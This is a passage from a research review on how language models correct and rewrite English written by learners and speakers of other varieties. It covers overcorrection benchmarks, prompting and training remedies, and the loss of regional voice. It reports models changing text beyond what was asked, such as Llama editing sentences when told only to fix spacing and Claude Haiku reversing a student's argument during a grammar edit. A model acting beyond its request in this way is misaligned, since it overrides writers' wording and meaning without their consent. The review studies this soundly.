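The calculation needs a control, because models may misjudge any rare form. A good control would be as rare as the form being tested and as odd to an American reader, but acceptable to tutors. "Appeal against the ruling" comes close. Americans usually write "appeal the ruling", so to them the British version has an extra preposition, like "discuss about the problem". Few tutors would object to it, though.

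Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shorter version is 32 times as common in both cases. Frequency alone then predicts a gap of 5 bits. If a model shows a gap of 5.3 bits for "appeal against" and 7.5 for "discuss about", the excess is 0.3 bits for the first phrase and 2.5 for the second. That 2.2-bit difference would be evidence that the model had learned something about "discuss about" besides its rarity. A real test would need about a hundred pairs, since one pair proves little.

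Results for different groups of forms would help to separate the possible causes:

| Explanation | British forms that tutors accept | World English forms that tutors often correct | African American forms that learners rarely produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional default based on frequency | No excess | No excess | No excess |
| Penalty on a stigmatised dialect | No excess | Depends on the variety's standing | Excess |
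| Prescriptive judgment from corrections | No excess | Excess | No excess |

"Discuss about" is more common in some places than others, and a model may estimate where a writer comes from. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with sentences that follow a paragraph from a Nigerian newspaper, and compare the results with counts from Nigerian newspapers. If the model disfavours the phrase only because it defaults to another region's English, that preference should largely disappear in this setting, but it might persist if the model has learned to treat the phrase as an error.

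An excess for often-corrected forms would not prove that learner corrections caused it. A model may have generalised from the many sentences in which "discuss" takes a direct object, or it may have learned from usage guides for native speakers. The researchers could check this by comparing forms that tutors often correct with similar forms they correct less often. If the excess rises with the number of corrections in the training data, other explanations become harder to defend.

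The test requires a model whose pretraining data are public, but most of the method already exists. Nayeem and Rafiei have figures for how often each spelling in their pairs appears in the corpus and how well models predict it, which would provide the data for British English. Nobody seems to have collected the same figures for forms that tutors correct.

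## Why models correct more than they were asked to

A model that writes "color" by default could still leave "colour" unchanged when it checks someone else's essay. Researchers measure how much models impose their own wording by comparing a model's changes with those a human corrector made to the same text.

### How researchers count unwanted changes

Much of the evidence comes from BEA-2019, a benchmark that Bryant, Felice and colleagues describe in *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*. They combined learners' texts from Write & Improve with essays by British and American undergraduates from the LOCNESS collection, and the same team of annotators corrected both. The development set, which researchers use to try out their systems, has one corrected version of each sentence, while the test set has five.

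A program called ERRANT compares each original with its corrected version and lists the location and new wording of each edit. A model's edit counts as right only if an annotator made the same change in the same place. Suppose an annotator deleted "the" from "There are a lot of benefits when we play the sports" and changed nothing else. A model that deletes "the" but also changes "a lot of" to "many" has made one matched edit and one unmatched edit.

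Precision, *P*, is then the share of the model's edits that match, and recall, *R*, the share of the annotator's edits that the model also made. A model that overcorrects typically has low precision and fairly high recall. The benchmark combines the two in the F0.5 score:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + FP + 0.25\,FN}$$

In the second version, *TP* is the number of matched edits, *FP* the number of unmatched ones and *FN* the number of errors the model missed. An unmatched edit has four times the weight of a missed error.

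Karpo and Chernodub, in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, used this score to compare prompts on seven models. Their plain prompt told the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to return a copy if there were none. A stricter prompt demanded minimal edits and banned paraphrasing, stylistic changes and improvements in fluency. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models of early 2026, had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 51.1% on the development set. With the stricter prompt, its precision was 70.2% and its recall 30.7%. The two scores are almost the same:

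$$\frac{1.25 \times 0.576 \times 0.511}{0.25 \times 0.576 + 0.511} \approx 0.562 \qquad \frac{1.25 \times 0.702 \times 0.307}{0.25 \times 0.702 + 0.307} \approx 0.558$$

### What a stricter request removes

The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of edits, so the last two columns of the table show how many edits Opus made for every 100 errors the annotator had marked.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Matched edits | Unmatched edits |
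|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.6% | 51.1% | 56.2 | 51 | 38 |
| Minimal edits | 70.2% | 30.7% | 55.8 | 31 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, with a list of error types | 67.9% | 33.9% | 56.6 | 34 | 16 |
| Minimal edits, with eight examples | 66.1% | 40.6% | 58.8 | 41 | 21 |
| Minimal edits, with both | 66.5% | 41.3% | 59.3 | 41 | 21 |

The stricter prompt removed about two thirds of the unmatched edits, which means much of the overcorrection depends on how people phrase the request. But it also removed 20 of the 51 matched edits, not many fewer than the 26 Opus would have lost by dropping the same number of edits at random. The instruction seems to have made Opus more cautious in general, without making it much better at telling an error from an awkward phrase.

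The stricter prompt raised F0.5 by between 1.1 and 10.9 points for six of the seven models, but Opus's score did not improve. The six had more to gain because they started with lower precision than Opus, often below 45%. Recall fell for all seven, by 6 to 22 points.

Adding eight corrected sentences as examples restored half of the matched edits that Opus had lost, but also added eight unmatched ones. Opus had evidently left out some edits because its prompt didn't show what these annotators counted as an error. Karpo and Chernodub also tried listing the 25 error types that ERRANT recognises, with a sample correction for each. Adding this list to the examples slightly raised the scores of Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered those of the other five models.

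The researchers found another remedy by accident when, to save money, they put several unrelated sentences into one request and the models began to change less. The share of sentences that Gemini 3.1 Pro left unchanged rose from 34% with one sentence per request to 51% with 120. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it rose from 44% to 81%. Only about a third of the sentences have no marked errors, so at the largest batch size, at least 45% of all the sentences must have had errors and still been left unchanged by Qwen. The researchers suggest that a long request leaves the model with less attention for each sentence, so that it corrects only the most obvious errors, but they did not look inside any model to check. For the strongest models, batches of 15 gave the best balance between correcting too much and missing errors.

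Finally, they had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the prompts step by step, with some human guidance, and kept the changes that raised F0.5 on the development set. With the best of these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on the test set, compared with 78.70 for the best single model trained specifically for the task. Gemini's precision rose from about 53% with the plain prompt to 82.3%, the same as the trained model's.

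A general assistant can therefore keep to minimal edits almost as well as a specialised system. However, this took about a hundred candidate prompts per model, far more effort than someone who types "please check my English" will make. Some of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to the habits of one team of annotators. On CoNLL-2014, a test with different annotators, the rewritten prompts slightly lowered the scores of three of the seven models.

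### Training models to leave sentences alone

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, by Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, describes the specialised system that scored 78.70. Developers of earlier correction systems removed training sentences that needed no change, because those systems made too few corrections. Staruch and colleagues suspected that large language models made too many and needed more such sentences. They created them by pairing each corrected sentence with itself, so that the right output for "Alice has a cat" was the same sentence, unchanged.

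Gemma 2, an open model from Google, gained eight points of precision when its training data included the ordinary correct sentences that earlier developers would have discarded. Adding the new pairs cut the share of sentences with errors in the main training set from 69% to 41%, but raised precision by only two more points, to 71%. Recall fell from 59% to 57% with the ordinary correct sentences, and to 53% with the new pairs.

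Their best models trained first on sentences with errors and then on correct ones. The learning rate in that last stage strongly affected the results. Raising it from 0.0000002 to 0.0000005 increased precision from 69% to 80% but cut recall from 56% to 25%. Developers can therefore use the learning rate to adjust how cautious a model is, but too much caution leaves many real errors uncorrected, as a strict prompt also does.

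In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) filtered a model's edits without changing the model. They had it correct each sentence eight times with some randomness, counted how often each edit appeared, and kept only those above a threshold. A missing -s has one obvious repair, which should appear nearly every time, but a sentence can be polished in many ways, so any particular polish is more likely to fall below the threshold.

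One test sentence contained the error "the semester start" and ended with "the sunshine, beach, and travelling". A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B corrected "start" to "starts" but also changed "travelling" to the American "traveling" and added "the" before "beach". Keeping only the edits that appeared in at least four of the eight answers still left "traveling". When an edit had to appear in at least seven, only "starts" remained.

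On the BEA-2019 test set, voting raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 55% to 74% and lowered its recall from 63% to 54%. For every 100 marked errors, that is about 33 fewer unmatched edits and only nine fewer matched ones, a much better trade-off than Opus got from the strict prompt. Part of the improvement across the models tested has nothing to do with style, though, because they sometimes added irrelevant text after the corrected sentence. The scorer counts that text as an edit, and voting removes it.

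Voting works less well when a model makes the same unnecessary change every time. Goto and colleagues also used CWEB, a collection of website text in which only about a quarter of the sentences contain errors. For *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) had two experts correct this text with minimal edits. On CWEB's general websites, the best threshold was eight out of eight for all three untuned models, and even then only 38% to 42% of the remaining edits matched an annotator's. Many of the unwanted changes must therefore reflect consistent tendencies in the models, unless the experts missed many errors.

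### Corrections nobody requested

In all of these experiments, researchers asked the models for corrections. There is much less evidence on whether models make corrections when people ask for something else, but Staruch and colleagues found some by chance. The standard collections of corrected sentences have extra spaces around punctuation, as in "a cat .", so they asked Llama 3.1 70B to restore the normal spacing and change nothing else. It also made other changes in 6.5% of the sentences in the BEA-2019 development set and 8.4% of those in the FCE training data.

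A human had already corrected these sentences, but most of the extra changes still fixed real errors. The researchers checked 284 changed sentences from each collection by hand. In the development set, 81% of the changes fixed errors that the annotator had left in, 3% were optional, and 13% made things worse or failed to fix the problem. In the FCE data, the figures were 72%, 12% and 12%.

Llama therefore corrected more than it was asked to, but most of the extra changes were improvements. The prompt may also have contributed, because it labelled the two versions of each sentence as the source text and the corrected text. A better test would ask a model to translate, summarise or reformat a learner's paragraph without mentioning correction.

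In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić submitted 20 learner sentences to ChatGPT as a student might, and it returned corrected versions without explanation. Their account doesn't make clear whether they asked for corrections. Even if they didn't, correction was a reasonable guess at what the user wanted, because most of the sentences contained obvious errors.

### Where the habit comes from

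Models learn in pretraining to prefer likely wording, and this preference alone can cause overcorrection. Flachs and colleagues built a simple corrector from GPT-2, which had no training in correction beyond whatever its web text contained. The corrector swapped similar words into each sentence and kept a change if GPT-2 gave the new version a sufficiently higher probability than the original. On beginners' writing, 46% of its edits matched the annotator's, compared with 15% on general websites and 9% on a set of mostly government and university sites.

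For example, the program changed the unusual but correct sentence "All types of work are callings to individuals" to the incorrect "All types of work are called to individuals". The change cut the sentence's perplexity by about two thirds, whereas the average real correction in CWEB cuts it by 14%. Replacing unlikely words with likely ones works fairly well on beginners' writing, where unlikely words are often errors, but it harms good prose.

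When a user asks a modern assistant for corrections, copying each word exactly is usually the most likely continuation, so the model changes the text only where a change is probable enough. Experiments with Gemma 2 show that training data can shift these probabilities. A model trained only on examples that contain errors learns to find an error in every sentence.

Correction text on the web may not have this imbalance toward sentences with errors. Many Lang-8 sentence pairs have no change, and the imbalance arises partly when researchers discard those pairs before training a correction system. Grammar lessons are probably more one-sided, because a teacher who lists common mistakes has little reason to include sentences that need no correction.

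Models may also have learned to overcorrect from volunteers who rewrote learners' sentences freely. On JFLEG, a collection of fluency edits by crowdworkers, GPT-4 scored 65.0 on a measure of shared word sequences, according to figures compiled by Staruch and colleagues. The crowdworkers' own corrections averaged 62.4 when compared with one another, so GPT-4 resembled the crowdworkers slightly more than they resembled each other. Training on free rewrites might explain this, but a model that tends to produce likely wording would make much the same edits even if trained on no corrections, because the crowdworkers were asked to write what a native speaker would find natural.

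Vague requests can't be the whole explanation either. Karpo and Chernodub's plain prompt was limited to grammar and spelling and allowed for sentences without errors, yet the models still rewrote acceptable phrases. The prompt didn't define a grammatical error, however. Wording also mattered in the voting study, where Gemma 2's scores on the BEA-2019 development set had a standard deviation across ten prompts of 2.6 points with single answers and 1.2 with voting.

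The effects of prompts and of error-free training sentences are the best established, because researchers varied each one separately and measured the result. Nobody has done this for correction text in pretraining. GPT-2's behaviour suggests that models can overcorrect without such text, though it may well make overcorrection worse.

### References that list only some valid corrections

All the scores above count an edit as a mistake if it doesn't match the annotator's, but a good edit can differ from the annotator's. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten people correct the 50 student essays used in CoNLL-2014. Their ten corrections of one sentence, which began "To put it in the nutshell", were all different. One person wrote "In summary", several wrote "in a nutshell", and another left the phrase alone. Across all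 the essays, the most active annotator made 5,560 edits and the least active made 2,391.

A system's apparent precision therefore depends heavily on the choice of annotator. Bryant and Ng scored the same output from the best system of 2014 against different annotators, and its precision was 40% against the most active one and 25% against the least active. Human correctors did little better, with an average F0.5 of 45.9 when compared with one other annotator. Their average was still only 72.6 when they were compared with nine others, using the most favourable one for each sentence.

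The official CoNLL-2014 corrections come from two of the three annotators who made the fewest edits, which makes any system look more intrusive. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.8 against those two with the plain prompt, while human annotators averaged 56.7 against any two others. These results show that ordinary human editing can get a modest score. They don't prove that Opus corrects better than a person, because the essays have been public for years and it may have trained on them.

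In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) estimated how many valid corrections a sentence has. They asked crowdworkers to correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words, only where necessary and not for style. They then used the number of corrections that appeared just once or a few times to estimate how many others the workers would eventually have produced. The estimate came to about 1,350 per sentence. Other workers judged the rarest of the collected corrections valid 78% of the time, so the true number of valid corrections is probably somewhat lower, but still far more than any benchmark could list.

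A perfect corrector who chose among valid corrections as people do would have an estimated F0.5 of only 42 with two references. Each additional reference helps less than the one before. With 20 references, a perfect correction would exactly match one of them only about half the time.

Qwen3-8B had a precision of 61% on the BEA-2019 development set, which has one reference correction per sentence, and 74% on the test set, which has five. Both runs used the same prompt and batches of five sentences. The share of edits that matched no reference therefore fell from 39% to 26%. If the two sets are equally difficult, roughly a third of the edits that looked wrong with one reference would have matched at least one of five.

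References also contain plain mistakes. Staruch and colleagues calculate that at least 5% of the reference corrections in the development set are wrong, based on the errors that Llama fixed while adjusting spaces. A model that makes the right correction in those sentences loses points for it.

Incomplete references also reward timid systems. Choshen and Abend consider a system that has found a phrase it thinks is wrong. If it leaves the phrase alone, the scorer rewards it only when the phrase was fine after all. If it makes a change, the change must be valid and the references must contain it. Leaving the phrase alone is the better policy whenever

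$$p_{\text{correct}} \times p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

Here *p*(detect) is the probability that the phrase is wrong, *p*(correct) is the probability that the system finds a valid correction, and *p*(coverage) is the probability that a valid correction is among the references. Suppose these are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Correcting the phrase then has a 0.24 chance of success and leaving it unchanged has a 0.3 chance, so the system should leave it unchanged even though it is probably wrong. With complete references, correcting it would have a 0.6 chance of success.

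A missing -s usually has only one fix, so the reference corrections nearly always include it, but a badly chosen verb can be replaced in many ways, and the references may not include the one a system picks. A system can therefore raise its precision by fixing only errors like the missing -s, without getting better at correcting errors. This casts some doubt on the gains from better prompts. The instruction that gave Gemini its record score left out open-ended word choice and limited punctuation changes to a short list. That instruction suits the benchmark, but a learner who wrote the wrong verb might have preferred the plain prompt.

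Still, incomplete references can't account for all of the excess. Llama changed "travelling", which was already correct, and three quarters of the sentences in CWEB needed no correction, so edits to them can't be explained as alternative corrections. But the two experts who corrected CWEB agreed only moderately about which sentences contained errors, with a kappa of about 0.4 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). To find the true rate of overcorrection, researchers would have to judge the unmatched edits one by one, as Staruch and colleagues did with Llama's.

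### Are non-native writers corrected more than they should be?

Models may make more unnecessary changes to a non-native writer's text than to equally accurate text by a native writer. In *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Grammatical Error Correction Based on Language Proficiency*, Zeng, Kuang and colleagues (2024) compared learners at different levels. They gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, four examples and had it correct the Write & Improve texts in the BEA-2019 development set. Its precision was 36% for beginners, 31% for intermediate learners and 20% for advanced learners, and they concluded that overcorrection mainly affects advanced learners.

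Precision is a poor measure for this purpose, however, because it falls when there are fewer errors to find. A system that fixes half of all errors and makes five needless changes on every page has a precision of 67% (10 out of 15 changes) on a page with 20 errors, but only 17% (1 out of 6) on a page with two. Dividing Zeng and colleagues' counts of unmatched edits by the number of sentences reverses the order, giving 2.2 per sentence for beginners, 1.9 for intermediate learners and 1.7 for advanced ones.

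Flachs and colleagues provide a comparison with native writers, using two correction systems from 2019 that were both trained on learner corpora. The table gives results for the better system. The last two columns are calculated from its precision, its recall and the number of errors in each collection.

| Writers | Marked errors per 10,000 tokens | Precision | Unmatched edits per 10,000 tokens | Unmatched edits per 100 marked errors |
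|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1,561 | 55% | 490 | 31 |
| Intermediate learners | 1,051 | 55% | 300 | 29 |
| Advanced learners | 504 | 45% | 200 | 40 |
| Native students (LOCNESS) | 401 | 47% | 150 | 38 |
| General websites (CWEB) | 209 | 21% | 180 | 85 |
| Government, university and similar sites (CWEB) | 147 | 17% | 110 | 75 |

Beginners received more than three times as many unmatched edits as native students did in the same amount of text, but slightly fewer relative to the number of errors. The higher count doesn't mean the system was biased against beginners. An unmatched edit may be a different but valid repair of a real error, and beginners' texts contain many more errors to repair. Several errors in one sentence also multiply the number of valid corrections, which makes a match less likely.

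Advanced learners and native students make a fairer comparison because their texts have similar numbers of errors. The advanced learners' texts received about 31% more unmatched edits, but they also contained 26% more errors, so there is hardly any difference in unmatched edits per error. The other system had lower precision on native students' texts (33%) than on advanced learners' texts (39%). These results offer little evidence that correction systems disadvantage non-native writers once accuracy is taken into account.

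The website results suggest that systems trained on error-filled essays kept finding errors in text that had few. When Flachs and colleagues trained the better system further on 4,729 sentences from CWEB, its precision on the general websites doubled from 21% to 42%, and its recall fell from 23% to 17%. They also varied the share of sentences with errors in several collections by adding or removing correct sentences. Precision depended strongly on that share in every collection, but it still differed between collections with the same share, so the kind of writing matters too.

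None of this settles the question for current assistants, which might respond to signs of a non-native writer in ways that a 2019 system could not. A direct test would take sentences that all five BEA-2019 annotators left unchanged and compare how often a model edits those by learners and those by native students, after matching them for length and topic. Any edit to such a sentence is very probably unnecessary, whoever wrote it. The test set's corrections are not public, so the benchmark's organisers would have to run the comparison themselves or release the list of unchanged sentences.

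## Do models keep or replace the way non-native users write

Learners of English ask language models for help with their own texts, such as job applications, and also ask them questions. Researchers have found that models standardise the texts they rewrite, often going well beyond correcting errors, but partly match the user's English when they answer questions.

### Regional expressions

An employee in India might write to a colleague, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." A model asked to polish the message might return "Please complete the task & respond promptly." This keeps the request but removes the respectful "kindly" and two idioms of Indian office English. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) measures how often models make changes like these.

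Researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts, 951 of them in Indian, Singapore or Nigerian English and the rest in American English. They listed 108 features typical of the three non-American varieties, made up of words, politeness formulas and constructions. Five small open models then rewrote every text under three different instructions.

When told to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 53% of the listed features. The paper's headline figure is much lower, an average loss of about 10% per output. However, that average covers all 1,490 texts, which contained only 624 of the features in total, so texts with none seem to have been counted as losing nothing. The 53% figure is a better guide to how often the models remove an expression like "do the needful".

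The models removed 72% of politeness formulas and other social signals, 56% of grammatical constructions such as "discuss about", and 37% of distinctive words and idioms. This order doesn't fit well with the idea that models learned what to remove from tutors' corrections, because tutors presumably correct "discuss about" more often than "Respected sir". But the models were instructed to write professional text, so they may have changed greetings that they didn't treat as wrong.

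Asking the models only to improve clarity and grammar lowered the average loss by 19%, and asking them to also preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" lowered it by 29%. If the second reduction applies equally to the 53%, the models still removed about 38% of the features. Navneet and colleagues add that a model can keep a word but lose its function, for example when "kindly" no longer signals respect for a superior. In Mistral 7B's rewrites, the share of such cases rose from 8% to 23% with the preservation instruction. No speakers of the three varieties judged the rewrites, so it is uncertain whether they would agree.

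The study doesn't report how often the models removed American idioms from the American texts. A model told to sound professional would presumably remove "no worries" too. Without a figure for native writers, we can't tell whether writers elsewhere lose more.

### What writers in general lose

In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories from sources such as oral histories and Reddit. The study concerns writers in general, not learners. All three models moved each of the 13 style measures in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The vocabulary became more varied and the words longer. GPT-5.4 changed one writer's description of a break-up from "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken", although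 there was nothing to correct.

Asking the models to "rewrite" the stories instead of "improve" them made almost no difference. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone cut the average change by 32%, from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76, but 85% of the measures still moved in the same direction. Van Nuenen suggests that such an instruction limits what models add more than what they remove. For example, the increase in emotional words shrank by about 55%, while the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Contractions don't fit this explanation, because the instruction almost completely stopped the models from removing them.

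The rewrites were also hard to match to their originals. A program that compared patterns of letters and word length picked the right original out of 300 for 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but for less than 2% of those by Claude and Gemini. Random guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

Van Nuenen measured surprisal with GPT-2 and found that it was lower for the rewritten stories than for the originals. A preference for likely wording, learned from ordinary text, could therefore explain some of the loss of voice without any influence from correction text. It can't explain all of it, because surprisal fell most for GPT-5.4, which changed the style of the stories least, and fell least for Gemini, which changed it most.

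*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people revise essays. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, which they then revised using an expert's feedback. Three models revised the same first drafts with the same feedback. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

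Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The expert's feedback may have encouraged the models to change more than grammar, but the essays' emotional tone shifted even further when the researchers left it out.

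In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. The 55 people who could use GPT-4o mini chose how much to rely on it. Compared with people who had no model, the heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied. Since they chose to rely heavily on the model, they may have cared less about the essay from the start.

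Native speakers lose some of their voice too, so a model doesn't have to recognise someone as a learner to have this effect. Learners may lose more, because more of their wording differs from what a model would write. But none of these researchers gave models matched texts by native and non-native writers.

### Traces of a first language

Even very good writers leave hints of their first language in their English. Japanese, Chinese and Korean researchers, for instance, tend to use "a" and "the" less often than their European colleagues. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two open models to guess researchers' first languages from the abstracts of their papers, and used the models' accuracy to measure how much trace of the first language remains.

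The test set had 1,200 abstracts in computational linguistics, from eight groups of authors and three periods. Utami and Sasano inferred each author's group from names and affiliations, so some of the labels will be wrong. A classifier based on Qwen3 identified the right group for 73% of the abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would get 12.5%. Most of the decline therefore came before chatbots were in wide use. The researchers link it to the better machine translation that became available in 2016, though changes in research topics could also have contributed.

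To isolate the effect of rewriting, the study had three models rewrite the abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full fluency edit. On the oldest abstracts, classification accuracy fell from about 72% to between 38% and 57%, depending on the models. The table shows how often the Qwen3 classifier recognised each group in these abstracts before and after GPT-4o rewrote them.

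| Authors | Recognised before rewriting | Recognised after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| American | 70% | 77% |
| British | 56% | 11% |
| French | 64% | 26% |
| German | 70% | 49% |
| Italian | 82% | 46% |
| Chinese | 92% | 53% |
| Japanese | 72% | 42% |
| Korean | 76% | 77% |

After the abstracts were rewritten, British authors became the hardest to recognise, even though they are native speakers. The classifier labelled roughly twice as many abstracts American as before, which fits models' tendency to default to American English in their own writing.

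However, the classifier also labelled nearly twice as many abstracts Korean, and GPT-4o's rewriting surely did not make them more Korean. The classifier was trained on abstracts published up to 2021, so it may have responded unpredictably to a style absent from its training data. This probably explains part of the drop in accuracy, and a classifier trained on rewritten abstracts might detect more traces of the writers' first languages.

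In the most recent period, European authors' use of articles fell sharply, towards the level that had been typical of East Asian authors, so the groups are not simply converging on native English. If tutors' corrections had set the target, we would expect the East Asian authors to add articles instead. Utami and Sasano suggest that all the groups are moving towards a register that models tend to use, although they could not check which authors had used a model.

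Writers may also pick up a model's habits over time. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this process mathematically, treating a style as a set of probabilities for different words and constructions. Suppose that writer *i* prefers the style *r*, that everyone uses a model with the fixed style *q*, and that λ is the strength of the pressure to conform. Each writer's style then settles at

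$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\, r_i + \lambda q$$

Subtracting one writer's equation from another's shows that the difference between their writing shrinks to 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles. They keep 70% of that difference if λ is 0.3 and none if λ is 1. In this theory, models that adapt to each user can preserve more variety. Nobody has measured λ for real writers, so the theory describes a possible effect but doesn't predict its size.

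### Answers to imperfect prompts

The quality of someone's English could affect the answer to their question even when there is no text to rewrite. To test this, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, built the FABLE dataset from real requests for help with writing. They had a model translate Chinese requests into English of different qualities, varying content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters) on four-point scales. One request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level, while at the highest the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

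FABLE contains 190,911 such versions, and 34 open-weight models answered the same random sample of 5,000. Misspellings and grammatical errors in the prompts did not systematically increase errors in the answers. But prompts with thinner content, weaker organisation or poorer vocabulary received answers that a judging model rated lower on those same qualities.

The evidence that models mirror these qualities is weaker than the evidence that they don't copy errors. It comes from only three models, and the researchers did not adjust it for prompt length, although they did so in their main analyses. A long, detailed request naturally leads to a more detailed answer. Some requests also asked for edits to an existing text, where keeping the user's organisation may be part of the task.

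Answer quality also fell when prompts scored lower. Answers scored between 0.04 and 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale of overall quality for each point their prompts gained on one of the prompt scales. Going from the bottom to the top of one prompt scale would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, while using a model ten times as large added about 0.21. Another judging model assigned these quality scores, and it agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

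The content and mechanics of the requests affected answer quality most. The effect of content is hard to interpret because the instruction for the lowest level called for vague ideas, while the judge compared each answer with a full translation of the original request. An answer could therefore lose marks for missing something its prompt had never mentioned. This problem applies less to mechanics, where bad spelling in the prompts apparently made answers worse without appearing in them. Grammar had a small effect in the main analysis and the opposite effect in a check with pairs of similar requests, so there is little evidence that grammatical errors alone did much harm.

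*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also found that spelling mattered more than awkward phrasing. The researchers put artificial errors into four instructions for translating a text, left the text itself unchanged, and tested six models. The correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original was 0.49 for realistic misspellings, such as "Tranzlate dhiss", but only 0.18 for learner-like phrasing, such as "Make this text in" followed by the name of a language. One of the four instructions worked better with simplified phrasing.

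The choice between the four starting instructions made more difference than most errors did. When Schmidtová and colleagues read a sample of the outputs, they found that the translations usually stayed much the same. Scores fell mainly because models added unwanted text that a reader could ignore, such as a copy of the source sentence or comments on word choice.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, found much larger losses. They used rules to turn test questions into beginners' English typical of speakers of eight languages, and added typing errors. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 86% with the original questions. Its accuracy fell by 15 points with learner English, by 5 with the heaviest typing errors, and by 20 with both. For Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, the losses were 21, 19 and 27 points. Llama's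 combined loss was well below the sum of its other two, perhaps because one kind of change had already made many questions too hard for it.

On a test of following instructions, typing errors lowered the scores of all four models in the study more than learner English did. GPT-5.2 lost 26 points with typing errors and 14 with learner English. When a judge compared answers to more open-ended requests, learner English lowered scores more for three of the four models, including GPT-5.2, which lost 6 points with learner English and 1 with typing errors.

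Earlier results from real people look very different. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. On tasks with an objective answer, GPT-4o was right for 94% of native speakers' prompts and 93% of non-native speakers' prompts. When it had to infer a reviewer's rating from a food review, it did better with non-native writers (84% against 77%). On text-generation tasks, all five models in the study also did slightly better overall with non-native speakers' prompts.

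The gap between a 15-point loss in one study and a 1-point loss in the other is probably due more to the kind of English tested than to the models. Most of the people in the older study rated their own English as advanced, while Liu and colleagues imitated only beginners. The rules Liu and colleagues used to convert the questions may also have damaged them. Learner English alone lowered scores by 19 to 22 points even on school-level maths problems, a large drop for problems that strong models solve easily. Testing human readers on the converted questions would show whether the questions still made sense.

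### One register for different users

A model that continues a learner's essay will tend to write learner-like English, but in a conversation it writes a different speaker's reply. On web forums, fluent speakers often answer learners' questions, and the example answers in post-training are presumably well spelled even when the questions are not. A model can therefore infer that the user is a learner and still reply in fluent English.

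Reusens and colleagues found that telling a model that the user was a non-native speaker could do more harm than the user's English did. When they told Claude 3 Sonnet to respond as if to a non-native speaker, its accuracy on non-native speakers' prompts fell from 87% to 63%, and it answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. The same instruction also lowered accuracy on native speakers' prompts to 63%. When the researchers wrongly presented non-native speakers as native, accuracy stayed at 87%. The labels had little effect on GPT-4o and may have little effect on current models, but the result shows that labeling a writer as non-native can change a model's answers independently of how the person writes.

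Models seem to write in much the same polished register for everyone, and take from the user mainly what to say and how much of it. Their answers provide good evidence of a firm standard for spelling and grammar. Content follows the user, though perhaps only because a fuller request gives the model more to work with. Style is much less flexible than content, since models change contractions, pronouns and politeness formulas in other people's writing, and instructions to keep the writer's voice only partly prevent this. The main evidence against a uniform register is that answers in FABLE had weaker vocabulary when the prompts did.

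Models could have learned from correction text to treat form and content differently, because a tutor who makes minimal edits fixes a learner's grammar and keeps the learner's ideas. But they could also have learned this from forum answers or post-training examples, which need not contain corrections. A tutor who made only minimal edits would also have left "I'm absolutely broken" unchanged.

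## Do models reward fluent wording over sound content

A model can penalise someone's English without editing it. Several researchers have tested for this by giving models the same content in different wording.

### The same answer in different wording

Jadhav and colleagues wrote standard academic English answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of every answer. One had grammatical and spelling errors, one was informal, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8". Two open models graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to take off marks for grammar, spelling, punctuation, style or non-standard English.

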